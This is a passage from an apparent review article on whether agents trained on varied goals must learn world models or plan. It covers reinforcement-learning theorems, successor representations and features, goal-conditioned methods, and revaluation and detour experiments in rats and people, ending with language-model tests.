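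This strange conclusion depends on how the goals are stated. Cifuentes notes that if the goals referred only to what the agent observes, a completely blind agent could be optimal without knowing anything about the world. A penalty for taking too long might also invalidate the proof, because wandering at random would no longer be optimal.

Nayebi instead uses goals about observations. The agent bets on whether an event will appear in its observations after a given series of actions. An agent with low average regret usually picks the right side when the event's probability is not close to 50%. But its choice does not reveal the exact probability, because a well-informed agent bets the same way whether the event has a 60% or a 90% chance.

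The observer can find the probability by offering the agent a choice between betting on the event and entering a lottery with known odds. If the agent prefers the event to a 70% lottery but not to an 80% one, it must put the event's probability between 70% and 80%. Nayebi proved that low regret over a range of such lotteries limits the error. With ten lotteries and an average regret of 0.005, the root-mean-square error is at most about 0.11.

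Nayebi's results also imply that an agent needs memory to keep its regret low. Suppose two histories end with the same observation, but an event has a 75% chance after one and a 25% chance after the other. An agent that remembers no difference between them has to bet the same way after both, so its average regret is at least one third.

A third approach lets the observer restart the world. In *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, Goyal and Yadav prove that with restarts, an agent optimal on a rich enough class of goals must encode a model that predicts its observations. The observer uses the restarts to recreate a history and test the agent again from the same point. Recreating a history exactly can take very many attempts. Accepting one that leaves the agent in roughly the same belief state reduces the number of attempts exponentially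 and adds only a small, bounded error.

### Which goals test a probability

These theorems apply to training on varied goals only if the training includes goals that depend on the transition probabilities. The either-or goals in the proofs depend on them directly, but they are unlike anything in an ordinary maze task. Cifuentes writes that they "do not rely on moving intelligently around the world" and instead require the agent to tell which event is more likely. An agent could pass the test by making one well-informed choice and then wandering.

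Suppose instead that we train the mouse to reach different squares as quickly as possible. From the middle square of the bottom row, getting through the sticky door takes 1/P pushes on average, while the detour takes three moves. The mouse should push if P is above one third and take the detour if P is below it. Its best policy is the same whether P is 0.4 or 0.9, so its choice shows only whether P is above or below one third. Other destinations might add a few more comparisons, but they would not determine P to within 0.05. In a world where actions have uncertain results, an agent can therefore be perfect at many ordinary navigation goals with only a rough model.

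Nayebi concludes that the family of tasks an agent is tested on determines which internal structure training selects. No theorem of this kind can show that an agent must track a difference that never affects its success. If the tasks fall into separate groups, the agent's memory must hold the distinctions each group requires. If conditions change in a way that reverses the right answer, its memory must track which conditions apply. Goals in a single fixed world do not test everything an agent would need elsewhere, because coping with changed environments can also require causal knowledge.

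The proof's goals are also complicated. With ten pushes, a single either-or goal covers all 1,024 possible sequences of successes and failures. Cifuentes found that, for deterministic agents, the goals can be as simple as a choice between two sequences, a run of successes and a run of failures. If P is 0.3, a perfect mouse prefers three failures in a row (probability 0.34) to one success, but prefers one success to four failures in a row (0.24). These two choices place P between 0.28 and 0.32. With longer runs of up to n attempts, the error shrinks in proportion to (log n)/n, which is faster than in the original theorem.

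Richens and colleagues used similar goals in their experiment. These goals are easier to state than the original ones but harder to train on, because long runs of successes are rare. If P is one half, 50 successes in a row occur about once in 10¹⁵ tries, so an agent that learned only from achieving such goals would almost never receive a reward.

Real tasks may call for accurate predictions in only some situations. Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026), in *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*, studied robots that arrange blocks on a table. Some instructions, such as picking up a block with nothing on top, are useful whether the robot has to build a tower or clear the table. They proved that an agent that can reliably carry out a set of such instructions must have a partial world model, one that predicts the results of those actions where they are possible. The model need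 not predict what happens when the robot tries to grasp a block on the other side of the room.

### A model in the policy is not yet a planner

Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no model-free path to general agents, meaning that such agents must learn a model. They state that the theorem shows the policy encodes a world model but does not show how the agent uses it, so their conclusion does not mean that agents must use the model to plan.

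The mouse with 72 stored moves had a model without planning, and an agent with a larger table could pass the observer's tests in the same way. The experiment's world has 20 states and five actions, which gives 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state. With 100 attempts for each combination, the observer needs at most 100 either-or goals per combination, or 200,000 in all. To do as well as possible on every goal the observer asks about, an agent could store the right first move for each goal, plus 380 moves for getting to each state from each of the other 19.

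The table would be useless for most other goals. The number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with depth, so no table could cover them all, and an agent competent at every goal would have to compute at least some of its answers. This is the storage argument again, and it is a better reason than the theorem to expect something like planning from a very general agent. But the theorem assumes the agent is competent. A training run covers only a sample of goals, and an agent that learns answers for those may fail on the rest.

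An agent's world model may be useful for AI safety even if the agent never plans with it. Richens and colleagues suggest that overseers could extract models from capable agents, whose knowledge of the world may exceed the overseers' own, and use these models to check whether plans are safe. The theorem makes this more promising for agents that can pursue long-term goals, since their policies must encode more accurate models.

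Letcher and colleagues trained a model-free agent to move a simulated two-jointed arm to four target positions, then recovered a model of the arm's dynamics from the agent's values. New policies trained entirely inside this model were nearly optimal at goals of a different kind, such as making the joints turn at a particular speed, even though the original agent had never trained on speed goals. The agent's values contained the information needed to achieve these goals, but the researchers had to extract the model and train new policies to use it.

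## Meeting varied goals without planning

Letcher and colleagues trained a simulated arm that reached its four targets using only stored values. Such values work only for the goals an agent trained on, but an agent can also store predictions of where it will go, which it can use for new goals.

The simplest store of this kind is the successor representation, which Peter Dayan introduced in 1993. It is the table of discounted future visits, M = (I − γP)⁻¹, from the formula for the value of a policy. Because V = MR, the agent can store information about its movements in M, separately from information about rewards in R.

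### A corridor of four rooms

Suppose a mouse walks through four rooms in a row, A, B, C and D. It always goes right, eats any food in a room before moving on, and leaves the maze after D, which ends the attempt. With γ = 0.9, its successor representation is:

| Starting in | Visits to A | Visits to B | Visits to C | Visits to D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.729 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
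| C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If D holds food worth 1, the values of the four rooms are the last column, so A is worth 0.729. If the food moves to B, the values are the second column, and A is worth 0.9. The mouse only has to change two entries in R to get the right value for every room. A mouse that stored only values would have to walk the corridor again before its value for A reflected the move.

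The mouse can learn M from experience. After each move from s to s′, it adjusts the row for s:

M(s, ·) ← M(s, ·) + α · [ 1ₛ + γ · M(s′, ·) − M(s, ·) ]

Here α is the learning rate and 1ₛ is a row with a 1 for state s and zeros elsewhere. The rule resembles Q-learning, but it predicts visits instead of reward. If α is 1 and the table starts empty, then after the mouse's first walk each room's row predicts only a visit to that room. The second walk adds the next room along, and after four walks the table is complete.

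Because the mouse updates each row from the next, the table is slow to recover when a route changes. Suppose the food is in D and the door between C and D closes, so attempts now end in C. If we put the mouse in C and let it find the closed door, the row for C becomes (0, 0, 1, 0) and C is correctly worth nothing. But the rows for A and B still predict visits to D, so A is still worth 0.729. The mouse has to walk from A twice more to correct both rows. A mouse with a one-step model would change one entry and then calculate the right value for every room.

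Russek, Momennejad and colleagues simulated both changes in grid mazes in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* (2017). Their agent first wandered at random and learned M. They then put it on a square with a new reward, without letting it walk there. It took the shortest route to the reward when they returned it to the start. In the second test, they blocked the usual route and let the agent discover the barrier only from the square next to it. The agent still headed for the barrier when returned to the start, and no choice of learning rate or other parameter let it pass this test.

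### The old policy in the table

Even when only the reward changes, M still describes the policy that the agent followed while learning. Suppose the food moves to A, and the mouse could walk left but has never done so. In C, it compares the rooms on either side. According to the first column of M, a mouse in either room never visits A, so both rooms seem worthless, although the food is only two moves away. The mouse would head for the food only from B, where A is one of the rooms it compares.

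A mouse that had learned M by wandering at random would do better. It visits nearby rooms more often than distant ones, so its values rise towards the food from every direction. This is why the agent in the simulation could find the new reward. Russek and colleagues also trained an agent to seek one reward from two starting points, then put a larger reward elsewhere. The agent still went to the smaller reward from one of the starting points.

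They tried two remedies. One agent stored a one-step model and recomputed M before each choice. It could then handle the barrier but not the larger reward, because it still computed M for the old policy. Another agent replayed remembered moves between choices and updated its predictions as if it would take the best action now available. With 10,000 replayed moves, it passed every test. But replay is a form of background planning, and with too little of it the agent passed only the first test, a new reward within reach of its old policy.

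An agent with a successor representation can also contain a world model in the strict sense. Lehnert and Littman (2019), in *Successor Features Combine Elements of Model-Free and Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, show that the calculation can run backwards:

P = (I − M⁻¹) / γ

In the corridor, M⁻¹ has 1 along the diagonal and −0.9 just to the right of it, which shows that each room leads to the next. This recovers only the moves the policy makes. If the agent also stores predicted visits for each possible first action, an observer can recover the full transition function. The agent itself chooses an action by multiplying and adding stored numbers, without following candidate routes. M takes more storage than a map because it has one entry for every pair of states. For the ten-by-ten grid, that is 10,000 numbers, compared with 180 bits for a map of the walls.

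### Successor features and several policies

Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, extended the idea to worlds with too many states for a table. Their agent describes each step by a few features φ, such as the amounts of food and water it provides. It stores ψ(s, a), the discounted total of each feature that it can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows a given policy. If the reward is a weighted sum of the features, φ · w, the value of the action is

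Q(s, a) = ψ(s, a) · w

A new goal is then a new list of weights w. A hungry mouse might use (1, 0) and a thirsty one (0, 1). If nobody tells the agent the weights, it can use ordinary regression to estimate them from a sample of rewards.

To avoid depending on one old policy, the agent stores a separate ψ for the best policy on each of several earlier tasks. Given a new w, it computes the value of each action under every stored policy and takes the action with the highest value. Barreto and colleagues call this generalized policy improvement. They proved that if the predictions are exact, the agent does at least as well as it would with any single stored policy. It does better than it would with any of them if no one policy is best everywhere.

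This can still fall short of the best behaviour. Suppose a mouse may empty only one bowl, and it has learned one policy for getting food and another for getting water. At a fork, the left door leads to 10 grams of food and the right door to 10 grams of water. The middle door leads to a second room with three bowls, which hold 9 grams of food, 9 grams of water, and a mash with 7 grams of each. Now the mouse comes to value food and water equally. Ignoring discounting, the middle door is worth 9 under either stored policy, so the mouse takes one of the side doors and gets 10, although the mash would have been worth 14. If the mouse had started in the second room, it would have chosen the mash, because it compares every available action there. To choose the middle door at the fork, it would have had to foresee that it would later depart from both old policies.

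Barreto and colleagues also proved a limit on how much the agent can lose compared with the best policy for a new task:

loss ≤ 2 / (1 − γ) · ( φ_max · min ‖w − wⱼ‖ + ε )

φ_max is the largest size of the feature list, the minimum is the distance from the new weights to those of the nearest earlier task, and ε is the largest error in the agent's value estimates. Suppose φ_max is 1, the weights have length 1, rewards are never negative and γ is 0.9. No policy can then earn more than 10 in total. If the estimates are exact and the nearest earlier task is 0.1 away, the agent loses at most 2. At a distance of 0.5 the limit is 10, which guarantees nothing. The guarantee also weakens as γ approaches 1, and ε grows if the features cannot express the new reward.

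In one experiment, an agent crossed four rooms to a goal and picked up objects on the way. The rewards for three classes of object changed every 20,000 steps, 250 times in all. The agent with successor features collected more than twice as much reward as one that reused old policies by another method, which collected about twice as much as plain Q-learning. In another experiment, an agent trained to move a robotic arm to four targets also improved at reaching eight others. But its features were the distances to all 12 targets, so the designers had already given it the quantities that would matter in the test.

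### One set of predictions for every reward

An agent that must be able to reach any state would need a feature for every state, and a continuous world has infinitely many. *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards* (Touati and Ollivier, 2021) proposed learning the features as well. This is a form of zero-shot reinforcement learning, in which an agent explores without reward and must act well as soon as it is given a reward function.

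Their agent represents each task as a list z of d numbers, and learns two functions that each output d numbers. The forward function F(s, a, z) summarises where the agent will go if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy for task z. The backward function B(s′) summarises the ways of getting to state s′. Training adjusts them so that F(s, a, z) · B(s′) matches the discounted number of future visits to s′, relative to how common s′ is in the training data. The policy for task z picks the action with the largest F(s, a, z) · z.

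Once the reward is specified, the agent computes z by averaging B times the reward over a sample of states. For a single target state, z is B for that state. The predictions now describe a policy chosen for the new task, so they avoid the corridor mouse's problem with its old policy. Touati and Ollivier proved that perfect training would give the best policy for any reward.

They tested the method in mazes, with a robotic arm and in the video game *Ms. Pac-Man*, where the goals were 148 positions on the screen. It did about as well as agents trained specifically to reach goals. The agent could also use the same predictions for tasks that those agents could not take on after training. It avoided forbidden places by subtracting their B lists from that of the target, and reached the nearer of two targets by adding their B lists.

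*Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach, 2026) shows that predictions can be exact only if each list has at least as many numbers as there are state-action pairs. The ten-by-ten grid would need 400 numbers per list, and a continuous world would need infinitely many. With shorter lists, the errors in value can be arbitrarily large for some rewards. Training is also difficult because the predictions and the policy depend on each other. In a world with three states and three actions, the method had not settled on correct predictions after 100,000 training steps.

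Zheng and colleagues' simpler version predicts visits only under the policy that produced the training data, then picks the best action according to those predictions. It performed 24% better on average across ten sets of control tasks. But its predictions again depend on the old policy, and Zheng and colleagues note that the agent may do poorly if the best behaviour is more than one step of improvement away, as it was for the mouse at the fork.

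Other results also suggest that current agents fall short of the theory. *Fast Adaptation with Behavioral Foundation Models* (2025) reports that four such methods improved by 10 to 40% when the agent could try different values of z for a few tens of episodes, adjusting which stored policy to use by trial and error.

### Goals as an input

A more direct approach is to learn a value Q(s, a, g) for every combination of state, action and goal. A neural network that takes the goal as an input can share what it learns between similar goals. Learning is difficult because the agent usually receives a reward only when it reaches the goal, which it rarely does early in training.

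Hindsight experience replay, which Andrychowicz and colleagues introduced in 2017, lets an agent learn from failed attempts. If a mouse sets out for the top left corner but ends up in the bottom right, its moves are still a successful route to the bottom right. The agent stores the attempt a second time with the bottom right as the goal, and learns from it as a success. This relabelling works because the goal has no effect on where the moves lead. In *Ms. Pac-Man*, Touati and Ollivier found that an ordinary goal-conditioned agent learned nothing until they added relabelling.

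An agent can also relabel an attempt with a goal from a different attempt, which may teach it routes it has never followed from end to end. But *Reachability Weighted Offline Goal-conditioned Resampling* (2025) points out that goals picked at random are often unreachable from the state they are paired with, so much of the training may be wasted.

Contrastive reinforcement learning needs no reward. The network is given a state and an action, along with one state that really came later in the same attempt and others from elsewhere in the data. It learns to score the real one highest. A high score means that the action makes the later state more likely than usual, so the agent can use its goal as the later state and choose the action with the highest score. These scores are another way to store long-run predictions of which states the agent will visit.

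### Farther goals and joined routes

An agent trained only on nearby goals might need a planner to break a long journey into short ones. *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Myers, Ji and Eysenbach, 2025) studies when such an agent can reach distant goals without one. An agent that already acts well gains nothing from a planner's waypoints, because it makes the same move whether it is heading for the final goal or for a waypoint.

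One way to encourage this is to have the network estimate distances that obey the triangle inequality, so that the distance to a goal is never more than the distance through a waypoint. Myers and colleagues proved that if an agent acts on such distances and behaves perfectly between all states less than some distance apart, it also behaves perfectly between states any distance apart. The proof repeatedly doubles the distance, using a waypoint to split each longer journey into two that the agent can already make. The proof applies only if the agent has mastered nearby goals everywhere, since one badly learned doorway could spoil every route through it.

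In a small maze, researchers estimated distances from short walks and then corrected them until they all satisfied the triangle inequality. The agent reached distant goals almost as reliably as near ones. The correction works much like a standard shortest-path algorithm, so it had in effect found the routes before the agent had to act.

Neural networks did less well. In a simple navigation task, a network built to satisfy the inequality kept about 80% of its success rate each time the distance doubled, while simpler distance networks kept about 50%. At 80%, an agent that always reached goals at one distance would reach about half of those eight times as far away. Myers and colleagues also trained a simulated four-legged robot on goals up to 10 metres away and tested it on more distant ones. Some methods generalised better than others, but all got worse with distance.

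A related ability is stitching, or combining parts of separate experiences into a new route. Suppose one mouse has walked only from A to B, and another only from B to C. If they pool their experience, Q-learning can pass the value of C back through B to A. Q-learning is a temporal-difference method, which means it updates its estimate for one state using its estimate for the next. Monte Carlo methods use only what happened later in the same attempt, so researchers have often assumed that they cannot stitch.

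Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues (2025), in *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?*, tested temporal-difference and Monte Carlo agents on a grid where an agent picks up boxes and carries them to targets. The agents trained on moving boxes to a neighbouring quarter of the grid and were tested on moving them to the diagonally opposite quarter. With one box, a temporal-difference agent was almost perfect, while the Monte Carlo agents did much worse than in training. With four boxes, the temporal-difference agent never succeeded. It often took one box towards the final quarter before moving the others to the neighbouring one, which produced arrangements it had never seen.

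In another task, the agents trained with one of three boxes already in place and had to move all three in the test. The route could stay within familiar arrangements of the boxes, and most of the Monte Carlo agents did nearly as well as in training. Using a larger network improved the results more than choosing the better of the two kinds of method. Using distances that obey the triangle inequality but can differ between the two directions made the results worse. Bortkiewicz and colleagues suggest that this extra flexibility did not help because every journey on their grid takes equally long in both directions.

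Choosing subgoals can also help agents that do not search. *MSPR* (2026) compares agents trained on recorded fragments of movement, each too short to reach the test goals. One agent used a learned policy to choose subgoals and another to reach them, so it did not need to compare possible routes. In tasks where agents observed the physical state directly, it averaged 87% success, compared with 61% for the best agent without subgoals.

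*Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data* (Sobal, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared stored predictions with planning. Its simulated world had two rooms joined by a door, and in one dataset no recorded journey went through the door. An agent called HILP, which stores states so that the distance between them reflects the number of steps between them, reached goals in the other room every time. An agent that planned with a learned model succeeded in 34% of trials, and four other agents without a planner succeeded in 8 to 26%. A planner with a better model might have done as well as HILP, but the result shows that an agent can combine experiences in a fixed world without search.

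### What tips the balance towards search

Varied goals reward reusable knowledge of the dynamics, but an agent can store this knowledge as long-run predictions. The theorem of Richens and colleagues allows for this because it concerns the information a policy contains, not how the agent uses it. Search has an advantage only under some further condition.

Changing routes are the best-supported candidate for a change that rewards learned planning. When Sobal and colleagues trained agents on several maze layouts and tested them on new ones, only the planning agent succeeded. Even HILP, which had been perfect in the two rooms, failed. Simulations by Russek and colleagues show why a stored table has this weakness. But an agent may cope with some changes by working out which dynamics it faces. Bobrin and Zisman (2025), in *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Behavioral Foundation Models to Unseen Dynamics*,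 found that forward-backward agents confuse the policies for different dynamics. Adding a network that infers the current dynamics from recent experience gave up to twice the return, without a planner.

Whether composite goals favor planning depends on how their parts combine. Stored predictions can handle a weighted sum of rewards, or a target with forbidden places, but they struggle more when the goal is to visit several places efficiently. Suppose a mouse must visit ten places by the shortest route, in any order. It could store the distance between every two places, but there are 3,628,800 possible orders, and the best one changes with the list of places. Comparing orders when the list arrives is a form of search, and storing an answer for every possible list soon becomes impractical. This argument is theoretical. The failure with four boxes is consistent with it, but Bortkiewicz and colleagues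 did not test a planner on the same task, and unfamiliar arrangements might have misled a planner's model too.

Some goals, such as spending equal time in every room, are not sums of rewards. Standard zero-shot methods cannot express these goals, but *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2026) extends stored predictions to them, so such goals do not by themselves require search.

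Limited storage harms stored predictions. Zheng and colleagues proved that lists that are too short must fail on some rewards, and Touati and Ollivier saw this happen in a maze. With lists of 25 numbers, their agent often stopped on the square next to its goal because its predictions blurred neighbouring squares together. With lists of 75 numbers, the predictions were much sharper. The agent with 25 numbers kept acting on its blurred predictions, and neither experiment shows that a network short of space will learn to search.

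## Changed rewards and changed routes in animals and people

An agent that stores long-run predictions can adapt at once when food moves but not when a door closes, while an agent that plans with a one-step model can adapt to either change. Psychologists can therefore let an animal or a person learn a task, change either the rewards or the routes, and infer from the next choice what the learner had stored. The earliest experiments changed only the reward.

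### Learning a maze without food

In 1929 Hugh Blodgett ran hungry rats through a maze once a day and counted how often they entered blind alleys. One group found food at the end from the first day, another from the third and another from the seventh. The two late groups entered many blind alleys until they first found food at the end, then soon entered about as few as the group that had always found it.

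Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik followed this up in 1930 with a maze of 14 junctions. One group of rats always found food, one never did, and one first found it on day 11. The data plotted in Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze* show that after this one meal, the third group did as well on day 12 as the group that had always found food.

According to Edward Thorndike's law of effect, animals learn an action because a reward follows it. The result cast doubt on this because the third group must have learned about the maze during the ten days without food, although their behaviour did not show it (Ormrod, 2008). Tolman called this latent learning.

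The speed of the change is also evidence against an explanation based on stored values. After its first meal, a rat that learned by one-step Q-learning would have a higher value only for the last correct turn. The turn before it would gain value after the second meal, and the effect of the food would take 14 rewarded runs to reach the first junction. A method that credits every turn of a successful run at once would be faster, but it would also credit the wrong turns the rat made before reaching the first meal.

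Other psychologists disputed both the result and its meaning. Reynolds in 1945, and Meehl and MacCorquodale in 1951, repeated Blodgett's experiment and did not find the sudden improvement. Followers of Clark Hull, who explained learning by reward, replied that the unfed rats might have found other rewards in being lifted out of the maze at the end of each run, and in exploring itself.

Even if the rats learned without any reward, they need not have planned. A rat that had wandered through the maze and stored how often each turn led to the end box would also have improved after one meal. It would only have needed to add the food to its record of rewards, as the wandering agent did in simulations by Russek and colleagues.

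Tolman's 1948 article "Cognitive Maps in Rats and Men" gave psychologists a name for what the rats had learned. Many later writers treat the article as a break with behaviourism, but Delmore argues in *Re-Charting Tolman’s Cognitive Maps* that reading it in the light of later psychology badly distorts its meaning. Attempts to demonstrate cognitive maps in laboratory rats and people from behaviour alone also remain controversial, according to *Navigation outside of the box*.

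One of its examples is the water maze, a round pool in which a rat has to find a platform hidden under cloudy water. Rats that had learned to reach it by one fixed path could take a new, direct path when released from a different point, but rats with damage to the hippocampus, a brain region involved in navigation, could not. However, the rats could see landmarks outside the pool throughout, and the experiment changed only the starting point, not the reward or the effect of any movement.

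### Swapping rewards or swapping connections

An experiment can distinguish stored predictions from planning only if it changes the connections between places as well as the rewards. Momennejad, Russek and colleagues ran such an experiment in 2017.

Fifty-eight people each played 20 short games. In the first phase of each game, they watched two sequences of three pictures, A-B-C and D-E-F. The first sequence ended in a larger reward, so people learned to prefer A as a starting point. In the second phase, the sequences began at the middle pictures, B and E. In eight of the games, C and F had swapped rewards. In another eight, the connections had changed, so that B led to F and E led to C. Nothing had changed in the other four. People then compared A and D again, though they had not seen either picture since the first phase.

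Both changes make D the better start. A person who stored only values would still prefer A, because neither A nor D had appeared since the change. A planner would switch to D in both cases. Someone with a successor representation would switch after the rewards changed, but not after the connections did, because they would still predict that A leads to C.

People's preferences shifted after both changes, but more when the rewards had changed. The gap between the two shifts was about 0.4 times its standard deviation across people, compared with about 1.2 for the gap between games with changed connections and games with no change. People also took longer to answer after the connections had changed. They adapted better as they played more games, but there was no sign that practice helped more with one kind of change than the other.

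A simpler explanation would be that people always plan but learn new rewards more easily than new connections. The researchers tested this in a second experiment, in which 88 people moved a figure through the rooms of a castle. In a simplified version, the right-hand door leads to 10 coins. The left-hand door leads to a room with two exits, one to 5 coins and the other to 1. A person who has learned this goes right, but would choose the 5 coins if placed in the left-hand room.

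If the 5 coins become 20, a person who relies on stored predictions will switch to the left, because they already predict that the left-hand door leads to those coins. If the 1 coin becomes 20, they still predict that the left-hand door leads to the 5 coins, so they will keep going right. Momennejad and colleagues call the second case policy revaluation, because the new reward changes which exit is best. Only a reward has changed, so a planner who is slow to learn connections should have no trouble with it.

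People's odds of switching doors were 2.2 times as high after the first kind of reward change as after a change in connections, and 1.9 times as high as after policy revaluation. The odds after the last two changes did not differ significantly. After a change in connections, the odds were still ten times as high as in a control game in which the best door stayed the same.

Momennejad and colleagues concluded that people combine stored predictions with planning. People who relied only on stored predictions would not respond to changed connections, while people who relied only on planning would respond equally to changed rewards and changed connections. Combining planning with stored values instead would weaken both responses equally.

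The mixture's close fit to the first experiment is weak evidence, because the mixture has one more adjustable number than either of its parts and can match any pair of averages in which people respond more to changed rewards than to changed connections. The similar responses to policy revaluation and changed connections are better evidence, because the mixture has to treat these two conditions alike. The planning need not happen when people choose, since they could also have used the time between phases to replay what they had seen and update their stored predictions.

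### A larger study with a different pattern

Musial, Hall-McMaster and colleagues (2026), in *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts*, gave 520 people, half of them high-risk drinkers, a longer version of the castle task. Participants looked for cash in a virtual apartment or drinks in a virtual bar, along paths through ten states. They had 24 attempts to learn the best path, then nine that started partway along, where they could discover the change. In the test, they chose again from the beginning.

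The 130 low-risk drinkers in the apartment task often switched when a reward changed, but after a change in connections they switched no more often than in the control condition. The gap between the two kinds of change was larger than in the 2017 study. However, they did as well at policy revaluation as at the other reward changes, which neither an ordinary successor representation nor the 2017 mixture can explain.

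Musial and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that people stored predictions of where random choices would lead. In the simplified castle, random choices after the left-hand door lead to each exit half the time. If the 1 coin becomes 20, that door is worth an average of 12.5 coins, more than the 10 on the right, so the person switches. People could have learned these predictions in their first four attempts, which took them along each path once. The other explanation is a planner that learns rewards quickly and connections slowly, which the policy condition of 2017 had seemed to rule out.

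| | Larger reward on the expected path | Larger reward off that path | Changed connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored values | No switch | No switch | No switch |
| Stored predictions, learned policy | Switch | No switch | No switch |
| Stored predictions, random choices | Switch | Switch | No switch |
| Planning with an up-to-date model | Switch | Switch | Switch |
| People, 2017 | Most switching | Less | Less |
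| Low-risk drinkers in the apartment, 2026 | Frequent switching | Frequent switching | No more than control |

The random-choice account fitted the data somewhat better than the slow planner, and better still when combined with stored values. People also responded faster after changed connections (529 milliseconds) than after changed rewards (576 milliseconds), which would be unexpected if they were working out a new route. However, Momennejad and colleagues had already raised the possibility of the slow planner, whereas Musial and colleagues added the random-choice account after seeing their results. Musial and colleagues write that the data cannot clearly distinguish the two accounts.

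The longer paths may be one reason people coped worse with changed connections than in 2017, since planning over more steps takes more effort. The same change can also produce different responses in different settings. In the virtual bar, both high-risk and low-risk drinkers seemed to rely less on stored predictions and more on stored values.

### Old policies for new prices

In these experiments, people had learned one set of rewards before the change. In experiments published in 2021, Tomov, Schulz and Gershman instead trained people on several sets. Participants made two choices in a row to collect resources whose prices varied, then faced a new set of prices.

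The new prices tested whether people would reuse an old policy or plan afresh. The best destination might be one that no earlier policy had aimed for, as with the mouse that missed the bowl of mash. In three exploratory experiments and a larger preregistered one, people's choices fitted reusing old policies better than planning afresh. So even when goals vary during training, people may respond to a new goal by choosing among the policies they already have.

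### Detours

Outside the laboratory, people usually discover that a route has changed when they come to an obstacle. Tolman and Honzik also studied this situation, using rats that had learned three paths of different lengths to food. They blocked the shortest path and observed whether the rats took the second shortest.

Fakhari, Khodadadi and Busemeyer (2017), in *The detour problem in a stochastic environment*, gave people a harder version on a grid of 28 cells. Participants saw only their position and their goal, and had to discover ten hidden obstacles and several high-penalty cells by trial and error. Reaching the goal earned 100 points, and most moves carried a 1-point penalty. In the first experiment, the penalty was usually 75 points at one cell and always 45 at another, so the shortest path was not the best.

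People practised with random starts and goals for six blocks of 20 trials. In the first experiment, all 19 people whose data the researchers kept then chose the best paths more often than expected by chance. In the final blocks, an "accident" closed the best path on about a third of the trials, and people found out only when they reached it. From the junction just before it, they could take a short path worth less than 40 points on average, or go back and take a longer one worth 48.

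Stored values do not solve this problem, because the agent learned the value of stepping back when the usual path was open. If it relied on that value, it would step back, turn round and return to the obstacle.

Fakhari and colleagues compared 12 models of how people chose. They fitted each model to trials on which the best path was open, then used the same settings to predict choices when it was closed. Model-based learning predicted these choices best, and simple rules of thumb did worse. This is stronger evidence than a good fit to the detours would be, because the models' settings were not adjusted to match them.

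However, in the first two experiments the start and goal stayed the same throughout the final blocks, and people met the accident 13 times in 40 trials. They may have planned the first detour and then remembered it. The starts and goals varied in the third experiment, which made this harder. The researchers had also warned people that an accident might block a route, which may have encouraged them to consider alternatives in advance.

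### Rats, people and algorithms among moving barriers

de Cothi, Nyberg and colleagues (2022), in *Predictive maps in rats and humans for spatial navigation*, tested rats and people in the same maze. Nine rats walked on a platform of 10 by 10 removable squares, looking for a fixed but unmarked spot where they would get chocolate milk. Eighteen people searched for a hidden star in a virtual copy. Once they had learned where the goal was, the researchers removed squares to leave gaps that forced detours. There were 25 layouts, with ten attempts at each from different starting points and 45 seconds for each attempt.

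The researchers compared each route with three kinds of algorithm, which stored values, stored a successor representation, or searched a learned model. They first had each algorithm follow the route that a rat or person had taken, and calculated how likely it was to make the same choices. The successor representation gave the best match on 70% of the human attempts and 60% of the rats'. The algorithms that stored values gave the worst match in both species.

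An agent with a successor representation can cope with changed routes once it has walked them often enough, and here it had ten attempts at each layout. In simulations, these agents at first ran into the same dead ends as agents with stored values, but learned to avoid them after a few attempts.

When the algorithms chose their own routes, the planner reached the goal most often. It also did better than the rats, and than people on their first five attempts at a layout. Planning helped in this maze, but neither species behaved most like the planner overall. People's routes were closer to the planner's on the first five attempts and closer to the successor representation's on the last five. De Cothi and colleagues suggest that the brain saves effort by relying on stored predictions once they work well enough.

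The later attempts also needed longer routes, so the change may reflect the difficulty of planning as well as experience with the layout. The best of the three algorithms is not necessarily the one an animal uses. The comparison did not include an agent that combined stored predictions with planning or replay, although the 2017 experiments had suggested such a mixture. Rats may also choose routes for reasons that none of the algorithms accounted for, such as keeping to the edge for safety.

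The experiment also cannot show whether practice with moving barriers makes an animal more likely to plan. The layouts differed in difficulty and came in one fixed order, so the layouts themselves could have caused a change in behaviour between the first and the last. To find out, researchers would have to train some animals with moving barriers and others with moving food, then give both groups the same new test. The participants in all these studies also had a lifetime of experience finding their way around, which the experimenters did not control.

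### The same tests in words

*Evaluating Cognitive Maps and Planning in Large Language Models with CogEval* (2023) adapted many of these experiments for language models. The researchers described rooms, connections and rewards in text, then tested eight models, including GPT-4 and Claude 1, on changed rewards, changed connections, shortcuts and detours. The models succeeded on some simple maps, but on others they invented connections or went in loops. All eight are now several generations old, so their failures are a poor guide to current models.

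A gap between scores on changed rewards and changed connections would also be weaker evidence of a successor representation in a language model than in people. People who have watched the pictures must remember the old connections, whereas a language model's prompt contains both the old connections and the new ones. The model can fail because it misreads the description or loses track of a route, even if it has no outdated stored table.

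*Does Spatial Cognition Emerge in Frontier Models?* (2024) includes a different test, based on Tolman's work on shortcuts. A model first sees a walk through one of ten environments, as images or as maps made of text characters. It then has to navigate to a goal and can take a shortcut that the walk did not use. Its score depends on whether it arrives and how short its route is. A good score would show that the model can combine what it has seen into a new route. But neither the rewards nor the connections change between the walk and the test, so the score would not show how the model responds to a change such as a closed door.

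## How often goals must change before planning pays

The revaluation experiments changed a reward or a route once, after people had learned the task. Other rewards, such as prices, change constantly. A planner can respond to each change immediately, but an agent with stored values may also keep up by learning from each new reward. Planning is therefore worthwhile only if it earns enough extra reward to justify the time and effort it takes. In the most widely used test of planning in people, planning earns almost no extra reward, even though the rewards change constantly.

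### The two-step task

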